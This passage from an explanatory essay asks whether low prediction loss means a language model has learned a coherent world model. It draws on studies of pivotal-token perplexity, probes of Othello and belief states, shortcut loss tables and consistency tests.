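Average loss can also be low for reasons unrelated to the skill under test. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) compared sentences that differ in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They put both sentences in a prompt that labeled one as grammatical and the other as ungrammatical, then swapped the sentences. A model passes if the prompt with the correct labels has the lower perplexity. If it passes for the right reason, most of the change in perplexity should fall on the words that determine which sentence is grammatical, here "herself" and "himself", which Prins and colleagues call the pivotal tokens.

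The tests covered four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The pivotal tokens explained at most about 50 percent of the change on tests of grammatical gender, stereotypes, and whether a noun can perform an action. They explained more of it on a test of ambiguous sentences, and sometimes all of it. Accuracy and the pivotal tokens' share were not correlated across tasks, so a model could do well even when much of the change occurred at other tokens, including the final period.

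The 50 percent figure comes from a measure that averages the shares of the pivotal tokens and then subtracts the share of a typical token. If a pair has two pivotal tokens that together explain the whole change, their average share is one half, so such a pair can score at most 50 percent. A simpler measure that adds up the shares has no such limit, and by that measure, too, part of the change came from other tokens.

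Even so, a change on other words doesn't always indicate a shortcut. If Tom lends Ruth the umbrella instead of the reverse, a model that understands the story should change its predictions for many later words. Perplexity for a single token is also one divided by its probability, so a few very unlikely words can dominate the total. The results are better evidence that passing a benchmark doesn't show why a model passed than that these models lack the grammatical skill.

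### States that researchers can read and edit

Other experiments support the view that prediction produces a model of the state. In *Emergent World Representations*, a probe read the Othello board with high accuracy from the activations of a transformer that had seen only lists of moves. The researchers then edited the activations to correspond to a different board, and the model's predicted legal moves changed to match. The first probes had to be nonlinear because no weighted sum of the activations gave the color of a square. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a weighted sum does work if each square is labeled as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, and that edits based on that sum also change the predicted moves.

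In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences generated by hidden Markov models. An ideal predictor cannot see the source's hidden state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these with every token. For one source with three hidden states, the possible sets of probabilities form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found the same fractal in the activations of a transformer trained on that source, and it matched the ideal one more closely as the loss fell.

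With another source, many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) but only weakly matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). These distinctions were spread over several layers and no longer fully readable in the last one, which may explain why a test of a model's final predictions can miss them.

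Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this in *Beliefs in Feedback* to two simulated agents that respond to each other. A transformer trained on their joint behavior represented its beliefs about each agent separately, with a fit of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with the belief from a different history moved the next-token predictions about 98 percent of the way to the correct new ones. Such edits did not work well for every source the researchers tried.

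These models meet the definition of a world model because the representation affects the predictions. They don't contradict the taxi results, because a network can contain information about the state and use it for only some of its predictions. A probe of the shortest-path model found the right intersection 91 percent of the time, but the model still failed most tests of consistency.

Tracking the state of these sources also reduces loss substantially. Shai and colleagues illustrate their theory with a source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. A predictor that knows only how often each bit occurs has a loss of 0.69 nats per token. One that knows which of the three positions in the cycle comes next has a loss of 0.23, two-thirds lower.

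### How much loss a shortcut leaves

The loss that a shortcut leaves unclaimed, compared with a model that tracks the state, differs enormously between settings.

| Setting | Shortcut | Extra loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 0, 1, random bit | Overall frequency of each bit | 0.46 |
| Connect-4 with 1,000 rows | Every column always open | 0.02 |
| Copying 1,000 bits, one flipped | Copies the unflipped string | 0.014 |
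| Stories in which one token in 10,000 depends on who is alive | Even guess | 0.00007 |
| Shortest taxi routes | No way to handle detours | 0 |

The last row is the worst case for the hope that low loss will produce a coherent model. Ordinary web text is more like random walks than shortest paths in that it contains deviations, each of which raises the loss of a model with a rigid shortcut. People in stories change their minds, taxis get lost, Tom gives the umbrella back, and writers make mistakes and correct them. But writers often restate what has changed, so a model using a shortcut can recover without tracking anything.

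*The Smoothness Hypothesis* (Erik, 2026), a preliminary working paper from a company that builds models of dynamical systems, proposes a reason why prediction teaches more about language than about such systems. Changing one word of a sentence usually changes its meaning only slightly, while changing one number in an equation can turn a stable system into a chaotic one. Predicting words would then force a model to learn meaning, with exceptions for negation, quantifiers and long chains of reasoning. Erik admits that measuring this smoothness in language is an open problem, because the available measures of meaning treat a change from "5" to "7" as tiny. If the idea is right, a model's failure on orbits is weak evidence about most text and stronger evidence about the difficult minority, where the last nats may be.

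Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study includes one test on language itself, in which models judged whether statements about the seating of three people were consistent with earlier ones. GPT-4, since superseded, solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression. That test checked whether it judged five further statements the same way after two equivalent descriptions of the seating. If its errors were independent, misjudging about one statement in six would produce that score. The low score could therefore reflect unreliable reasoning as easily as the lack of a consistent state.

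Low loss does limit how often a model can be badly wrong about state in typical text. Suppose tracking the state would make a token almost certain, but a shortcut gives it a probability of 1 percent. Each such token adds 4.6 nats of loss. If this happened on 1.7 percent of tokens, it would account for the entire excess of about 0.08 nats per token that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated for the best public model. A shortcut that guesses evenly between two names adds only 0.69 nats each time, so this could happen on up to 12 percent of tokens. The real limits are tighter because obscure facts also account for much of the excess. These limits apply only to text like the test set, not to a user's unusual requests.

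Training can remove the remaining loss if the relevant examples keep coming and the network has room for the skill. Detkov and Thomson's models took about 13 times as long to get half of the unseen transitions right as to fit the ones they saw, and their training data kept rewarding the composition of actions. Novels provide a small reward for knowing who has the umbrella. Shortest-path routes provide no reward for finding the way back after a wrong turn, so further training on them would never teach it.
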